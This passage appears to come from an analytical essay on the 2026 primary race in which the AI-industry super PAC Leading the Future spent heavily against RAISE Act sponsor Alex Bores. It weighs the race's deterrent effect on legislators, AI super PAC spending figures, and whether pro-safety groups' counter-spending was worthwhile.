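LTF's claim to favour regulation had become more believable by then. Ball said the group now supported transparency and auditing for frontier models, which is close to what Bores had wanted. He also pointed out that Lasher, unlike Bores, favoured a moratorium on data centres, and he thought LTF might have done better to support Bores. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee speaking for himself, said he largely agreed.

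Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" interested in the race that he would not take his cues from either. So LTF spent $8 million and did not get a friendlier member of Congress. This is embarrassing for LTF, but it doesn't show whether the attack deterred anyone. A legislator comparing the two men could conclude that co-sponsoring an AI bill is safe but leading the effort to pass it is dangerous. If enough legislators conclude this, AI bills will have plenty of co-sponsors but nobody willing to lead the effort to pass them.

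Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #174*, expected candidates to draw a more hopeful lesson. He argued that a candidate whom LTF spends $10 million attacking can now expect about as much support from the other side, and will become famous in the process. That could appeal to an outsider with little to lose, but it is less attractive to an incumbent who would win comfortably if left alone, and no sponsor of a state bill can be sure of Public First's support.

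Mowshowitz told his readers to be sceptical of anyone who says "we lost but we got close so really we won". But he called the result a "Minor Victory for the pro-Bores side", partly because of Lasher's views and partly because of how people were likely to interpret the race. The first reason is weak, because Lasher supported the RAISE Act before any of this money arrived. His views made the defeat less damaging, but the pro-Bores side hadn't won them through the campaign. Whether the second reason holds depends on what politicians did afterwards.

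Some candidates' actions are encouraging for Mowshowitz's side. According to The New Republic, Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a tax on AI use to pay for apprenticeships, despite fears that the attack on Bores would make politicians more cautious. But Bores wrote before the vote that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. If that is right, some deterrence had already happened, although the leaders may have been thinking about AI money in general rather than LTF in particular.

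LTF spent relatively little on the general election. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might still be ahead. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) summarises The Intercept's late-October analysis of campaign finance records, which found that LTF and Public First had together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores's race. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By 26 October, LTF had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash.

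LTF's critics said the industry had underestimated how much people disliked AI and data centres. Public First's spokesman said LTF was "going dark" and its biggest backers were leaving. These explanations fit the figures, but they come from outsiders and a rival. LTF didn't answer The Intercept's questions. A super PAC that mainly wants friends in Congress also has an ordinary reason to avoid close general elections, because supporting likely winners in primaries gets it more for its money. Public First had held back even more, spending $1.1 million on the general election by the same date.

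The Intercept also found that LTF had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes it hard to see who produced its advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, had complained about this to the Federal Election Commission in May. LTF says its practices are legal, and the commission did not have enough members to act on the complaint.

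Bores stayed in AI politics. In September he launched Who Decides, a non-profit that aims to help advocacy groups trusted by Democrats agree on an AI agenda. Gioino reports that it had raised $10 million, hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, and would work in 11 battleground states. By his own count, seven major presidential candidates had been in touch with Bores since his defeat, as had 16 members of Congress in the previous week alone. He linked the recent calls to the resignation of an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, which had caused alarm in Washington. Still, these politicians evidently did not think it was dangerous to talk to LTF's first target.

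### Whether the pro-Bores spending was wise

Ball criticized AI safety advocates as well as LTF. He thought the advocates had become obsessed with the race and that it was perhaps a distraction. About $20 million had been spent, largely on expensive New York advertising during the Knicks' run in the basketball playoffs, and the favorite had won anyway. He also argued that super PAC donors can rarely tell whether their money changed a result, but they can see the advertisements and count what the other side spent. Each group can therefore use its rival's spending to ask donors for more money. Mowshowitz thought this argument "definitely has merit".

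The spending figures partly support Ball. Rogelberg puts pro-safety PACs' spending on all 2026 races at nearly $28 million by late June, and Jobs and Democracy PAC's $13.1 million for Bores was almost half of that. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won, according to a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. The network spent more on his race than on any other. The group's record somewhat overstates its influence, because AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win.

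Another objection was that the spending had needlessly antagonised Lasher, who agreed with Bores about the RAISE Act and was going to be in Congress. A supporter of the campaign replied online that this hardly mattered compared with raising Bores's chance of winning from perhaps 5% to 30%. He argued that co-sponsors are common, whereas Bores had helped to write the bill and used a great deal of political capital on it. That is a good reason to have preferred Bores, but it doesn't show that the last several million dollars were well spent.

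In October 2025, Neyman estimated that giving the campaign $85,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, according to a reader's comment on *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. If outside spending of $13 million to $19 million produced the whole improvement from 5% to 30%, each point cost between $500,000 and $800,000, six to nine times as much. Both estimates are guesses, and campaigns can buy advertising time more cheaply than super PACs can. But the comparison is consistent with Mowshowitz's warning in November that extra money in a congressional race soon stops helping.

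The better defence of the spending is that it was meant to reassure other politicians. Early in 2026, Carson said in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star" would destroy them if they took up AI policy. For that purpose, large-scale help mattered even if Bores lost. Pat Ryan, a New York congressman who had endorsed him, said afterwards that Bores had shown "that taking a principled position comes with backup". Letting LTF spend $8 million unopposed would have been worse for Carson's purpose.

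The source of the money was a weakness, though. Anthropic's connection to Public First allowed Lasher to treat both sides as AI companies trying to buy a seat, when Bores had hoped to run against the industry. The Intercept reported that Anthropic had given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money not be used on elections, but few voters would know that. Guardrails Alliance later paid for a poll in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio in which about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance had an interest in that result, and people often overstate how much such help affects their vote. If the finding is even partly right, it applies to candidates backed by Anthropic's allies as well as to those backed by LTF.
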